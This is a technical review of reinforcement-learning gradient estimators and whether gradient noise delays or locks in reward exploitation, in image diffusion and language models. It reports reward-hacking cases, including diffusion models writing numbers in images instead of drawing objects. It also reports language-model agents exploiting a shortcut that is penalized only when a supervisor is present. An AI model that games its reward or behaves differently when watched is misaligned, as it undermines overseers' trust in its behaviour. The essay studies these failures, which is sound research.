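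$$\hat g = r(x_0,c)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$$

where $c$ is the prompt, $x_t$ is the partly denoised image with $t$ steps to go and $x_0$ is the finished image. The method needs only the score of each image, so it works with any reward.

Many image reward models are neural networks, so researchers can also calculate how the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) pass these derivatives back through the denoising steps to the diffusion model's parameters, a method they call DRaFT. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) describes DRaFT as the first-order counterpart of a policy gradient, because it uses the slope of the reward as well as its value.

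| Method | How it estimates the gradient |
|---|---|
| DDPO | Weights the random choices behind each image by the image's score |
| DRaFT | Differentiates the reward through all the denoising steps |
| DRaFT-K | Differentiates through the last $K$ steps only |
| ReFL | Stops at a random late step, predicts the finished image and differentiates the reward of the prediction |
| DRaFT-LV | Adds noise to the finished image several times, denoises each copy in one step and combines the reward gradients |

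AlignProp, another method from the same period, also differentiates the reward through the denoising steps.

A simple case shows how much noise the slope can remove. Suppose an image consists of $d$ numbers, the policy controls their averages $\mu$ and adds independent Gaussian noise to each, and the reward is linear with slope $w$. The derivative of the reward is exactly $w$ for every image, so it has no noise. A policy gradient with the mean reward as baseline gives $(w\cdot z)z$, where $z$ is a vector of $d$ standard normal numbers. Its average is also $w$, but its variance is

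$$(d+1)\lVert w\rVert^2$$

With $d = 10{,}000$, the noise in a single estimate is about 100 times as long as the gradient. Averaging the policy gradient over about 10,000 images would reduce the noise to the length of the gradient.

### Speed and loss of diversity

Differentiating through the reward makes training much faster. Clark and colleagues compared DRaFT, which uses this approach, with DDPO on the LAION aesthetic predictor, a network trained to rate images from 1 to 10, using 45 animal names as prompts. DDPO reached an average score of 7.4 after scoring 50,000 images. They report that DRaFT was more than 200 times faster, which implies that it needed fewer than 250 images to reach the same score.

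The images improved at first, but training eventually collapsed to very similar images with high scores. This counts as an exploit here because the predictor scores each image separately and ignores variety. The paper does not report how many images each method had scored when the collapse began, or the aesthetic score at that point. It therefore shows that fast methods can lose diversity, but not that they lose more than DDPO does at the same score.

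Models trained with DDPO also exploit their rewards. When Black and colleagues rewarded images for being hard to compress, the diffusion model eventually produced only noise. In another experiment, the vision-language model LLaVA described each image, and the reward measured how well the description matched the prompt. When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the diffusion model learned to write the number in the image instead of drawing that many animals, as in one image with "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles.

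They also trained a model on four prompts with ImageReward, a learned model of human preferences, and no KL penalty. They scored the images with the aesthetic predictor as well. Within 25,000 scored images, the aesthetic score had begun to fall for one prompt, "four wolves in the park". Black and colleagues considered this overoptimization neither severe nor unreasonably fast.

Policy-gradient noise also did not preserve diversity in a later toy experiment. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a three-layer network to generate points from several clusters, some of which earned high rewards. DDPO failed to raise the reward with a strong KL penalty, and with a weak one it had severe mode collapse, meaning it stopped producing most of the clusters. They also found that Flow-GRPO, a newer method that applies GRPO to image models, exploited a reward for legible text by producing noisy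 images with blurry backgrounds.

### DRaFT-1 and its low-variance version

DDPO and DRaFT differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of variance. DRaFT-1 and DRaFT-LV are more alike. DRaFT-1 differentiates through only the last denoising step, and DRaFT-LV was designed as a lower-variance version of it. With two extra noisy copies of each image, DRaFT-LV learned about twice as fast as DRaFT-1 and used about 10% more computation.

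The extra copies average out only the noise from the last step. If $A$ is the variance from the choice of prompts and images and $B$ is the variance from the last-step noise, DRaFT-1 has a variance of $A+B$ per image, and DRaFT-LV has about $A+B/3$. If $B$ dominates, Adam's useful movement per update should rise by a factor of up to $\sqrt3$, or about 1.7, which is close to the measured speed-up.

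Clark and colleagues trained models on one of two reward models, HPSv2 and PickScore, and evaluated them all with HPSv2. When PickScore is the proxy, HPSv2 can serve as a rough gold reward:

| Training | HPSv2 score, trained on HPSv2 | HPSv2 score, trained on PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2695 | 0.2695 |
| DRaFT through all 50 steps | 0.3033 | Not reported |
| ReFL | 0.3427 | Not reported |
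| DRaFT-1 | 0.3467 | 0.2875 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.3536 | 0.2870 |

The two models trained on PickScore improved by almost the same amount on HPSv2, 0.0180 for DRaFT-1 and 0.0175 for DRaFT-LV. DRaFT-LV did slightly worse on animation, concept art and paintings, but better on photographs. These results show no sign that lower variance caused a large loss of gold reward by the end of training.

However, the study does not report the PickScore values these two models reached, so the comparison is not at equal proxy reward. When trained on HPSv2, DRaFT-LV gained about 9% more proxy reward than DRaFT-1. If it also gained 9% more on PickScore, its HPSv2 gain per unit of PickScore would be about 11% lower than DRaFT-1's. Even then, DRaFT-LV could simply be further along the same proxy-gold curve, where each additional unit of proxy reward brings less gold reward.

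HPSv2 is also an imperfect gold reward because it may share errors with PickScore. Both were fine-tuned from the same image-and-text model, OpenCLIP-H, on human comparisons of generated images. A policy that exploits a shared error would appear to have improved.

Clark's group also tried a noisier reward to prevent the collapse in diversity. They applied dropout to the aesthetic predictor, randomly switching off parts of it each time it scored an image. The images still collapsed at a dropout rate of 0.95. This is evidence against the idea that any large source of noise protects diversity. However, dropout can change the average reward as well as its variance, and the evidence is sample images rather than a measured gold reward.

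Clark and colleagues trained a small set of added weights and, after training, multiplied them by a constant below 1, which moved the model part of the way back to its original state. When they trained on HPSv2 and used PickScore to judge how well the gains carried over, this scaling worked better than either early stopping or a KL penalty. However, all the runs used the low-variance estimator.

### What else differs when the reward supplies its slope

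A reward gradient can reveal changes that the policy rarely samples. Clark and colleagues demonstrated this with an image classifier as the reward. For example, they prompted the diffusion model for a mouse but rewarded images that the classifier labelled as a cat. The fine-tuned model mostly kept the shape of the requested animal and added cat-like textures. The classifier's derivatives showed which textures to add, whereas DDPO would have needed to sample images in which those textures happened to be slightly stronger.

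In the linear example, this advantage comes entirely from lower variance. Both estimators have the same average, so DDPO would eventually find any direction that can be found using the derivative. Noise does not change how the average update is split between real improvements and adversarial textures.

The gradient estimates used in practice differ in their average. Clark and colleagues found that the DRaFT-1 gradient was nearly orthogonal to the gradient computed through more than 30 denoising steps. They attribute the poor results of backpropagating through that many steps to exploding gradients, so differentiating through the reward does not guarantee a stable estimate. DDPO's estimate is also biased, because the version used in most experiments clips its updates, as PPO does.

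The two kinds of estimator can also find different exploits. Derivatives give no information about a reward that changes only in jumps, but a policy gradient can still learn from images that fall on the higher side of a jump. The misspelled numbers exploit worked on a reward based on a written description, and that reward has no simple derivative with respect to the image.

The training settings also differ. DDPO normally updates the whole denoising network with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. In the aesthetic experiments, DRaFT trained only the small set of added weights, with a learning rate of $4\times10^{-4}$. The 200-fold difference in speed is therefore between complete training recipes.

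In *VARD*, Dai, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to predict the average final reward from a partly denoised image, then differentiated through its predictions, which works even if the original reward has no derivative. They report faster learning than with policy gradients, and less reward hacking. So faster, less noisy training need not produce more exploitation. But the method also includes a KL penalty, and averaging over possible final images dampens extreme rewards. Either could explain the reduction in hacking.

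### Comparing estimators for language models

Language models are harder to train with reward gradients because text consists of discrete tokens. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) gives this as one of the main differences from image generation. A small change to the policy's parameters changes a token's probability, but the sampled token either stays the same or becomes a different one, so there is no derivative to pass back.

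The reward can be differentiated with respect to the policy's parameters if the reward model receives a weighted mixture of possible tokens at each position instead of a single token, because the mixture changes smoothly with those parameters. But the reward model was trained on real text, so its scores for mixtures may be wrong in new ways. This low-noise gradient estimate would therefore follow a different objective from an ordinary policy gradient, and any increase in reward model exploitation might not be due to the lower noise.

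Most comparisons for language models are between policy-gradient algorithms and usually measure accuracy. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025) compares the three algorithms by training models on the Countdown number puzzle. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that can keep sampling prompts until it has groups with both right and wrong answers. Larger groups made GRPO and DAPO more stable and accurate. This supports using less noisy estimates to learn the task, but accuracy does not show how quickly the policy would exploit a flawed reward.

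Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, did measure exploitation. They converted small grid-based games into text and trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to play them. Each game that allowed hacking had an observed reward for training and a hidden reward for evaluation, which correspond to proxy and gold reward.

In one game, the observed reward includes a penalty for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden reward always includes it. Trained models took the shortcut, and for the smaller ones the hidden reward stayed near zero as the observed reward rose. At 14 billion parameters, the observed reward reached about 40 and the hidden reward about 25.

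Çağatan and Zhao then compared GRPO with GiGPO. GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same credit, whether the action was good or bad, which adds noise. GiGPO also compares different actions taken from the same position in the game. Crediting actions separately can reduce this noise, but the policy learned the same exploit with both algorithms.

Better credit assignment made no visible difference in this case, but the study did not measure gradient variance, and GiGPO also changes the average update. The models also found the shortcut almost immediately and rarely tried the safe route. An estimator that makes rare discoveries easier to learn from could have a larger effect on an exploit that the initial policy almost never produces.

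### The group-size problem

Increasing GRPO's group size changes the average update as well as its variance, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and then divides by its standard deviation. Varying group size therefore doesn't isolate the effect of gradient noise.

Suppose an exploit earns a reward of 1 and every other response earns 0. If exactly one of the $G$ responses is the exploit, the group's mean reward is $1/G$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{G-1}/G$. The exploit's score after normalization is

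$$\frac{1-1/G}{\sqrt{G-1}/G} = \sqrt{G-1}$$

If the policy produces the exploit with a small probability $p$, about $Gp$ of the groups contain it once. The algorithm averages over the $G$ responses in each group, so the expected push towards the exploit is about

$$Gp\cdot\frac{1}{G}\cdot\sqrt{G-1} = p\sqrt{G-1}$$

This is an original calculation, and it holds when $Gp$ is much less than 1.

| Method | Expected push, $G=8$ | Expected push, $G=64$ |
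|---|---|---|
| GRPO | $2.6p$ | $7.9p$ |
| Group mean subtracted, no division | $0.88p$ | $0.98p$ |
| RLOO | about $p$ | about $p$ |

Going from 8 to 64 responses per group therefore triples GRPO's push towards a rare exploit, even if averaging over many groups removes all the noise. So faster exploitation with larger groups would not show that noise had been protective.

The same formula applies to rare correct answers, so larger groups strengthen the push towards difficult skills as well as rare exploits. At a given proxy reward, they would make the policy worse only if exploits were rarer than the real improvements that compete with them.

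The effect is smaller when the scores of ordinary responses vary. Suppose those scores have a standard deviation of 1, and an exploit scores 3 above the ordinary average. A single exploit then has a normalized score of about 2.0 in a group of 8 and 2.8 in a group of 64. The score is still higher in the larger group, but by a factor of 1.4 instead of 3.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also exaggerate tiny errors. If seven responses have exactly the same score and the eighth scores 0.001 more, its normalized score, or advantage, is almost the same as if it had scored 1 more. Lian warns that nearly equal rewards can produce disproportionately large advantages. A small constant in the denominator limits this effect only when the differences are very small.

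RLOO avoids this problem because it subtracts the mean reward of the other responses and does not divide, so its average update is the same for every group size.

### Rewards with more or less spread

A reward model can also speed up or slow down training without changing how noisy the gradient is relative to its length. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, the spread of scores among the policy's responses to one prompt, and distinguishes it from the variance of gradient estimates. Low reward variance slows training, while low gradient variance usually speeds it up.

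The policy with two responses shows why. If the better response has probability $p$ and its reward is $D$ higher than the other's, the reward variance is $p(1-p)D^2$ and the gradient is $p(1-p)D$. Halving $D$ halves the gradient, so the policy learns more slowly under plain gradient ascent. With the mean reward as baseline, the gradient noise also halves, so the noise-to-signal ratio stays the same.

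Razin and colleagues prove a more general result for language models trained with exact gradients. The time needed to raise any reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}$$

where the reward variance is that of the proxy under the initial policy. Making the reward variance eight times smaller therefore doubles this lower bound. It applies to gold reward as well as proxy reward, because a policy that barely changes cannot improve much on either.

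A perfectly accurate reward model, meaning one that ranks every pair of responses correctly, can still give all the likely responses nearly the same score. In that case, an inaccurate reward model can raise gold reward sooner if it clearly separates one good response from the rest.

To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with RLOO, using reward models that varied in accuracy and reward variance. A separate, high-quality reward model provided the gold reward. The table gives the correlation between each property and the gain in reward after one pass through the training prompts:

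| Property of the reward model | Correlation with gain in proxy reward | Correlation with gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own responses | −0.76 | −0.28 |
| Average of reward variance and overall accuracy | 0.68 | 0.94 |

The negative correlations do not mean that accuracy does harm, because the researchers tested few reward models and deliberately included a perfectly accurate one with low reward variance. But the results show that how fast proxy reward rises is a separate property from what share of that rise is real.

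During the first couple of passes, training on some of the proxies raised gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. In longer runs, gold reward under the proxies levelled off sooner and could fall. A comparison that stopped early would therefore have favoured a proxy that did worse later.

In another experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest reward variance produced the largest rise in proxy reward for every initial policy. It was also inaccurate, and gold reward was not correspondingly high. The reward model, not the accuracy of the gradient estimate, caused what looks like faster exploitation. A test of gradient noise must therefore use the same reward model, with the same scaling, in every run.

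### An experiment that would isolate the effect

A direct test would start every run from the same policy, with the same reward model, gold model, prompt set and learning rate. Only the variance of the gradient estimate would change, while its average stayed the same. Using more prompts per update lowers the variance this way for RLOO, but those runs also use more responses.

Another design keeps the number of responses equal. For each update, the researchers would split the batch into two independent halves and calculate a gradient from each, $\hat g_1$ and $\hat g_2$. They would then update the policy with

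$$\frac{\hat g_1+\hat g_2}{2} + c\,\frac{\hat g_1-\hat g_2}{2}$$

The second term averages to zero, so $c$ does not affect the expected gradient. If each half has variance $V$, the combined estimate has variance $\tfrac{V}{2}(1+c^2)$. Setting $c=0$ gives the full-batch gradient, and $c=3$ gives ten times its variance. The added noise has the same pattern across parameters as real sampling noise. This matters because label noise and spherical Gaussian noise had very different effects in the image-classification experiments by HaoChen and colleagues.

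Adam and gradient clipping would interfere with the test. Adam would turn a difference in noise into a difference in average step size, and clipping would change the average of noisy gradients more than that of less noisy ones. The cleanest test would therefore use plain gradient ascent without clipping. A second set of runs with Adam could then show whether the result holds under normal training conditions.

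The main result would be gold reward at matched levels of proxy reward, with the number of updates needed to reach each level reported separately. Before each measurement, the researchers should briefly train a copy of the policy with a lower learning rate and no added noise, because noise could otherwise hide how far the run had progressed.

Researchers would need several runs at each noise level because differences between random seeds could easily hide the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the standard deviation between seeds, at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 16 runs at each of two noise levels. A difference half that size would require about 63 at each level. Small models would make this many runs practical, but the results might not hold for larger models.

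None of the experiments described so far meets all these conditions. Li, Wang and colleagues doubled the batch size at a fixed learning rate but did not measure gold reward. In the side experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, the strength of the gradient penalty changed along with the noise. The comparison of DRaFT-1 with DRaFT-LV used the same reward model and learning rate for both methods and evaluated them with a second reward model, but it did not compare them at equal proxy reward.

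## How gradient noise can make exploitation more likely

Gradient noise can push a policy into an exploit as well as out of one. If the policy happens to sample an exploit and the update reinforces it, the policy samples it more often, and each new reward strengthens it further. The noise that might undo the change shrinks as the policy becomes more deterministic. We call this process lock-in.

### Lock-in with equal rewards

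If both responses of the earlier two-response policy, A and B, always earn a proxy reward of 1, the true gradient is zero and exact gradient ascent would leave the policy unchanged. REINFORCE without a baseline still changes it. If $p$ is the probability of A, sampling A raises $\theta$ by $\alpha(1-p)$ and sampling B lowers it by $\alpha p$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate.

With $\alpha = 1$ and an even start, a run that happens to sample A five times goes like this:

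| Sample | Change in $\theta$ | Probability of A afterwards | Noise in the next estimate (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A | +0.50 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| A | +0.38 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| A | +0.29 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| A | +0.24 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| A | +0.20 | 0.83 | 0.37 |

The first five samples from this policy are all the same in 27% of runs, compared with 6% for five tosses of a fair coin, because each sample makes the policy more likely to give the same answer again. After five samples of A, sampling B would bring the probability of A back down to 0.68, but the policy now gives B only one time in six.

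The average change in $\theta$ is zero at every step, so the noise favours neither response. But the random walk slows as the policy approaches certainty, so the policy spends most of its time nearly certain of one response. By contrast, Hu and colleagues' algorithm, which relies on an accurate critic, keeps using every action tied for best.

Now suppose A is an exploit, B is an honest response, and the policy starts by giving A 10% of the time. Because $\theta$ has no average drift, the chance of reaching one limit before another depends only on the distances to them. A probability of 10% corresponds to $\theta = -2.20$, and the limits of 1% and 99% to $\theta = \pm 4.60$. If the steps are small, the chance that the exploit reaches 99% before it falls to 1% is

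$$\frac{4.60 - 2.20}{4.60 + 4.60} \approx 0.26$$

In this example, noise has therefore made the policy worse by raising the average rate of exploitation from 10% to about 26% with no change in proxy reward. If the rate had started at 90%, noise would have lowered it to about 74% by the same calculation.

A baseline equal to the mean reward would stop this walk, because both responses' scores would equal the baseline. Random scoring errors restart it, and GRPO's rescaling of scores can magnify those errors.

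However, noise alone takes a long time to lock a policy in. With a learning rate of 0.1, one response per update and scoring errors with a standard deviation of 1, the exploit takes about 21,000 updates on average to reach either limit. This time is inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. In a run of a few hundred updates, noise alone would matter only if single updates substantially changed a response's odds.

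### Equal variance, different outcomes

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, showed that variance alone does not predict where training ends. They compared baselines that lie equally far above and below the variance-minimizing one, which makes their variances equal. In the two-response example with rewards of 1 and 0 and $p = 0.1$, the variance-minimizing baseline is 0.9. These are the updates for baselines one unit away on either side:

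| Baseline | Estimate after the better response | Estimate after the worse response | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | +0.99 | −0.01 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 1.9 | −0.81 | +0.19 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

Under this policy, the first ten samples would all be the worse response about a third of the time. Each of those samples makes the better response less likely with the lower baseline and more likely with the higher one. Chung and colleagues call the behaviour with the lower baseline *committal*, because the policy becomes more likely to repeat what it has just done, and the behaviour with the higher baseline *non-committal*.

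Chung and colleagues' main experiment had three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The initial policy chose the best action only 0.6% of the time and the worst one 88% of the time. They used the natural policy gradient and ran each baseline 15 times. With the variance-minimizing baseline, the policy sometimes settled on the second-best action. This also happened with a baseline 0.5 lower, which quickly made the policy deterministic. With a baseline 0.5 higher than the variance-minimizing one, every run reached the best action, though some took longer. Chung and colleagues also proved that, for a problem of this kind, the variance-minimizing baseline has a positive probability of leading to the second-best action, while a different baseline with higher variance leads to the best action with certainty.

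A similar pattern appeared in a grid of four rooms, where the best goal was in the furthest room. Low baselines made the policy lose entropy faster, and the lowest left it unable to reach any goal. Policies trained with high baselines earned more reward but never fully converged.

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, explain such failures with the *committal rate*. Suppose the policy samples the same action at every update. The committal rate is the largest $\kappa$ for which the total probability of the other actions falls at least as fast as $1/t^\kappa$ after $t$ updates. If $\kappa$ is above 1 for a bad action, the product of that action's probabilities over infinitely many updates can stay above zero, so the policy may never sample anything else.

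The plain policy gradient for a softmax policy has a committal rate of exactly 1, which is just low enough to rule out a run repeating one response forever. The natural gradient without a baseline has an infinite committal rate. In the equal-reward example with a learning rate of 1, it would make about 82% of runs repeat their first response forever.

With exact gradients, the natural gradient always reaches the best action, exponentially faster than the plain gradient does, so its failures come from sampling. The proofs also hold for any fixed batch size, so a larger batch can make failure rarer but can't rule it out. Mei and colleagues suggest that these failures explain why practical algorithms related to the natural gradient, such as PPO, can give very different results from different random seeds. Their results extend from single decisions to sequences of them, but assume rewards without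 random error and a separate parameter for each action, which is far simpler than training a language model.

*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proved that, despite gradient noise, the plain policy gradient eventually reaches the best action with certainty if the learning rate is small and constant. No action's probability falls faster than $1/t$, so the policy keeps trying every action. The noise also shrinks as progress slows. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the guarantee to any constant learning rate.

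Eventual success can still take a very long time. In that work's simulations with four actions, one run in ten was still stuck after a million updates at a learning rate of 100, and three in ten at a learning rate of 1,000. In *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), a policy that started with an 88% preference for the second-best of 20 actions took about 8 million updates to leave it. That study used the natural gradient with the expected reward as the baseline. The baseline guaranteed success by making updates less aggressive, although the variance was unbounded with or without it.

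In all these results, the best action is the one with the highest training reward. If that action is an exploit, an algorithm that reliably finds the best action will reliably find the exploit, while a policy stuck on a worse action may not be exploiting the reward at all. Lock-in causes exploitation when the policy finds the exploit before another action with equal or higher training reward. The proofs for the plain gradient also assume that no two actions have the same expected reward, so they don't cover a checker that gives full marks to both a sound derivation and a lucky guess.

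### Finding rare exploits

A policy has to sample an exploit before it can lock in. Suppose each response has a probability of 0.001 of being an exploit, and the policy stays the same while it generates 40,960 responses:

| Responses per update | Updates | Chance that a batch contains the exploit | Expected appearances in total | Weight of one appearance in its update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 640 | 6% | 41 | 1/64 |
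| 512 | 80 | 40% | 41 | 1/512 |
| 4,096 | 10 | 98% | 41 | 1/4,096 |

With larger batches, the exploit appears after fewer updates, but not after fewer sampled responses. Each appearance moves the policy further when the batch is smaller. At a fixed learning rate under plain gradient ascent, one appearance in a batch of 64 moves the policy eight times as far as one in a batch of 512.

Larger moves make discovery of the exploit depend more on chance. Suppose the exploit earns a reward of 2 and the honest response earns 1, with the mean reward as the baseline and a learning rate of 1. With exact gradients, a policy choosing between these two responses gives the exploit half the time after about 1,010 updates. With one sampled response per update, the first exploit appears after 1,000 updates on average. Each appearance multiplies the exploit's odds by about 2.7, so the gaps between exploits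 shrink, and the policy takes about 1,580 updates on average to give the exploit half the time.

Noise therefore delays a single rare exploit on average, but in about 9% of noisy runs the exploit takes over within 500 updates. If 20 prompts each have their own rare exploit, and the policy answers every prompt once per update, the chance that at least one exploit takes over its prompt within 500 updates is about 85%. After 500 updates of exact gradient ascent, the policy would still give each exploit only about 0.2% of the time. A real network shares its parameters between prompts, so an exploit it learns on one prompt can spread to others.

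Noise can also make an exploit disappear for a while. In the same example without a baseline, every honest response earns a positive reward and makes the exploit slightly less likely. About half of runs produce no exploit in their first 1,000 responses, and by then the exploit's probability in those runs has halved. With the mean reward as the baseline, that probability would have stayed almost the same. The policy can lose rare skills in the same way.

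The initial policy may matter more than gradient noise. Gupta and Joshi note that a policy cannot exploit a faulty checker if it is too weak to produce the trigger. In one study they review, Llama-3.1-8B did not learn to hack even after priming, while Qwen models of similar size did.

### Training on random rewards

Training on rewards that carry no information tests whether noise can build up habits by itself. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models with GRPO and gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 at random. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Llama and OLMo models generally gained little or got worse.

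Before training, the Qwen model wrote Python code, which it could not run, in 65% of its answers. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without it. During training with uninformative rewards, the share of answers with code rose to over 90%. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, the shift to 90% would have added only about 8 percentage points to overall accuracy, so something else must have improved too.

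Pure noise is a poor explanation for the shift, because in the random walk with equal rewards, the pushes up and down on a habit cancel out on average. A consistent rise in one habit suggests that the algorithm's updates strengthen it on average. Shao and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's clipping, which limits the relative change in a token's probability. With a 20% limit, a token at 0.5 can rise to 0.6 in one update, but a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Updates with no useful signal could therefore strengthen whatever the model already does most.

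Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. When they repeated the training, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They also calculated that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That calculation is less convincing than the experiments, because the unclipped part averages to zero under random rewards. A consistent bias adds up faster than random errors do, so a bias one-seventeenth the size of the noise would equal the accumulated noise after about 300 updates.

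The paper's own explanation is that strong models benefit because most of their responses are already correct, so random rewards do less damage. A distilled Llama model did improve from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 updates without clipping, before its gradients exploded. But in the paper's model of the process, random rewards give correct responses no advantage on average. Less damage could explain why strong models train more smoothly, but not why they improve.

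Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that training on random rewards helps the model retrieve answers it has memorized. Random rewards did not meaningfully improve performance on newly generated arithmetic problems. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) also distinguishes remembering an answer from learning how to answer.

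Some of the gain may also come from how the starting score was measured. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found discrepancies between the accuracies in several such papers, including this one, and those from official scores and standardized evaluations. Shao and colleagues themselves found that Qwen's initial score depended heavily on the prompt, and that even an irrelevant prompt could sometimes raise it.

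Gupta and Joshi consider the cause an open question because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping. But the experiments show that training can change a model's habits substantially when the reward favours none of them. If a model's common habits include padding or flattery, an algorithm that favours common habits could strengthen those too, though none of these studies tested this.

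### Entropy collapse

A policy undergoes *entropy collapse* when it loses most of its entropy early in training. It then produces nearly the same response each time and rarely samples anything that could change its behavior.

Entropy collapse does not require gradient noise. Chen and colleagues discuss an approximation for the change in entropy in one update when there is no clipping:

$$\Delta H \approx -\operatorname{Cov}\big(\log \pi(y\mid x),\, A(x,y)\big)$$

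Here $A$ is the *advantage*, the response's score relative to the baseline. If likely responses tend to score above average, the covariance is positive and entropy falls, even with exact gradients. A drop in entropy is therefore poor evidence that noise has locked a policy in.

Under random rewards the covariance is zero, so any change in entropy must come from effects that the approximation leaves out. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. They also calculated that, without clipping, noise lowers the entropy of a two-response policy on average when both responses have probabilities between 0.176 and 0.824, and raises it outside that range. Noise tends to make a balanced policy less balanced. Once the policy is very lopsided, sampling the unlikely response moves it a long way back, which raises average entropy.

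Accuracy improved in both sets of runs, so entropy did not determine performance. But on harder questions, accuracy could fail to improve as entropy fell, because the policy was concentrating on wrong answers.

Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues also found no simple relationship in their September 2026 study of ordinary rewards, *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*. They trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters with groups of 4 or 16 responses. On school mathematics, entropy fell in all three. The model that kept the most entropy had the highest accuracy, but a different model earned the highest reward. On science questions, however, the most accurate model had low entropy.

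Larger groups did not consistently help either. After training on school mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 40.3% on one related test with groups of 4 and 30.8% with groups of 16, but on another test it scored slightly higher with the larger groups. Each setting had only two runs, and group size changes GRPO's average update as well as its noise, so these results cannot isolate the effect of noise.

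The timing of the collapse affects whether the policy ends up exploiting the reward. The policy may never find an exploit if it collapses onto honest responses before sampling one. It can also collapse onto an exploit, and then it may never find the honest response that would have scored higher.

### When noise delays exploits and when it fixes them in place

One reply to the case against noise is that chance works both ways, because noise can also make a policy miss or abandon an exploit. The two-response policy shows when each effect is stronger. Suppose the exploit's expected proxy reward exceeds the honest response's by $D$, which may be negative, and each score has a random error with standard deviation $s$. The algorithm averages $n$ responses per update and uses the mean reward as the baseline. If the learning rate $\alpha$ is small and scoring errors cause most of the noise, the chance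 that an exploit starting at 10% reaches 99% before it falls to 1% is approximately

$$\frac{1-e^{-2.40k}}{1-e^{-9.19k}}, \qquad k = \frac{2nD}{\alpha s^2}$$

This is an original calculation. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, it gives:

| Exploit's proxy reward relative to the honest response | 1 response per update | 10 responses per update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 higher | 91% | Over 99% |
| 0.01 higher | 45% | 99% |
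| Equal | 26% | 26% |
| 0.01 lower | 12% | Under 1% |
| 0.05 lower | Under 1% | Under 1% |

Noise sometimes leaves the policy stuck on an exploit that scores slightly lower than the intended behavior, even though a run with less noise would almost certainly have abandoned it. If the exploit scores slightly higher, noise protects the policy from it more than half the time. When the rewards are equal, the larger batch doesn't change the odds, but the process takes ten times as many updates.

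In this example, noise can stop the policy from learning behavior that earns slightly more reward, whether that behavior is a useful skill or an overrated habit. It offers little protection against an exploit with a large reward advantage, such as the superfluous brackets that sharply raised a judge's scores in Ackermann and colleagues' experiment. Sharpness doesn't affect the outcome here because both responses depend on the same parameter in the same way.

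Noise is therefore most likely to protect against overoptimization when the run is short and there are few exploits, each with a small advantage in proxy reward. It is most likely to harm when an honest response would score at least as well as the exploit, or when there are many rare exploits and the policy could find one by chance and spread it to other prompts. A high learning rate strengthens both effects because each chance sample moves the policy further.
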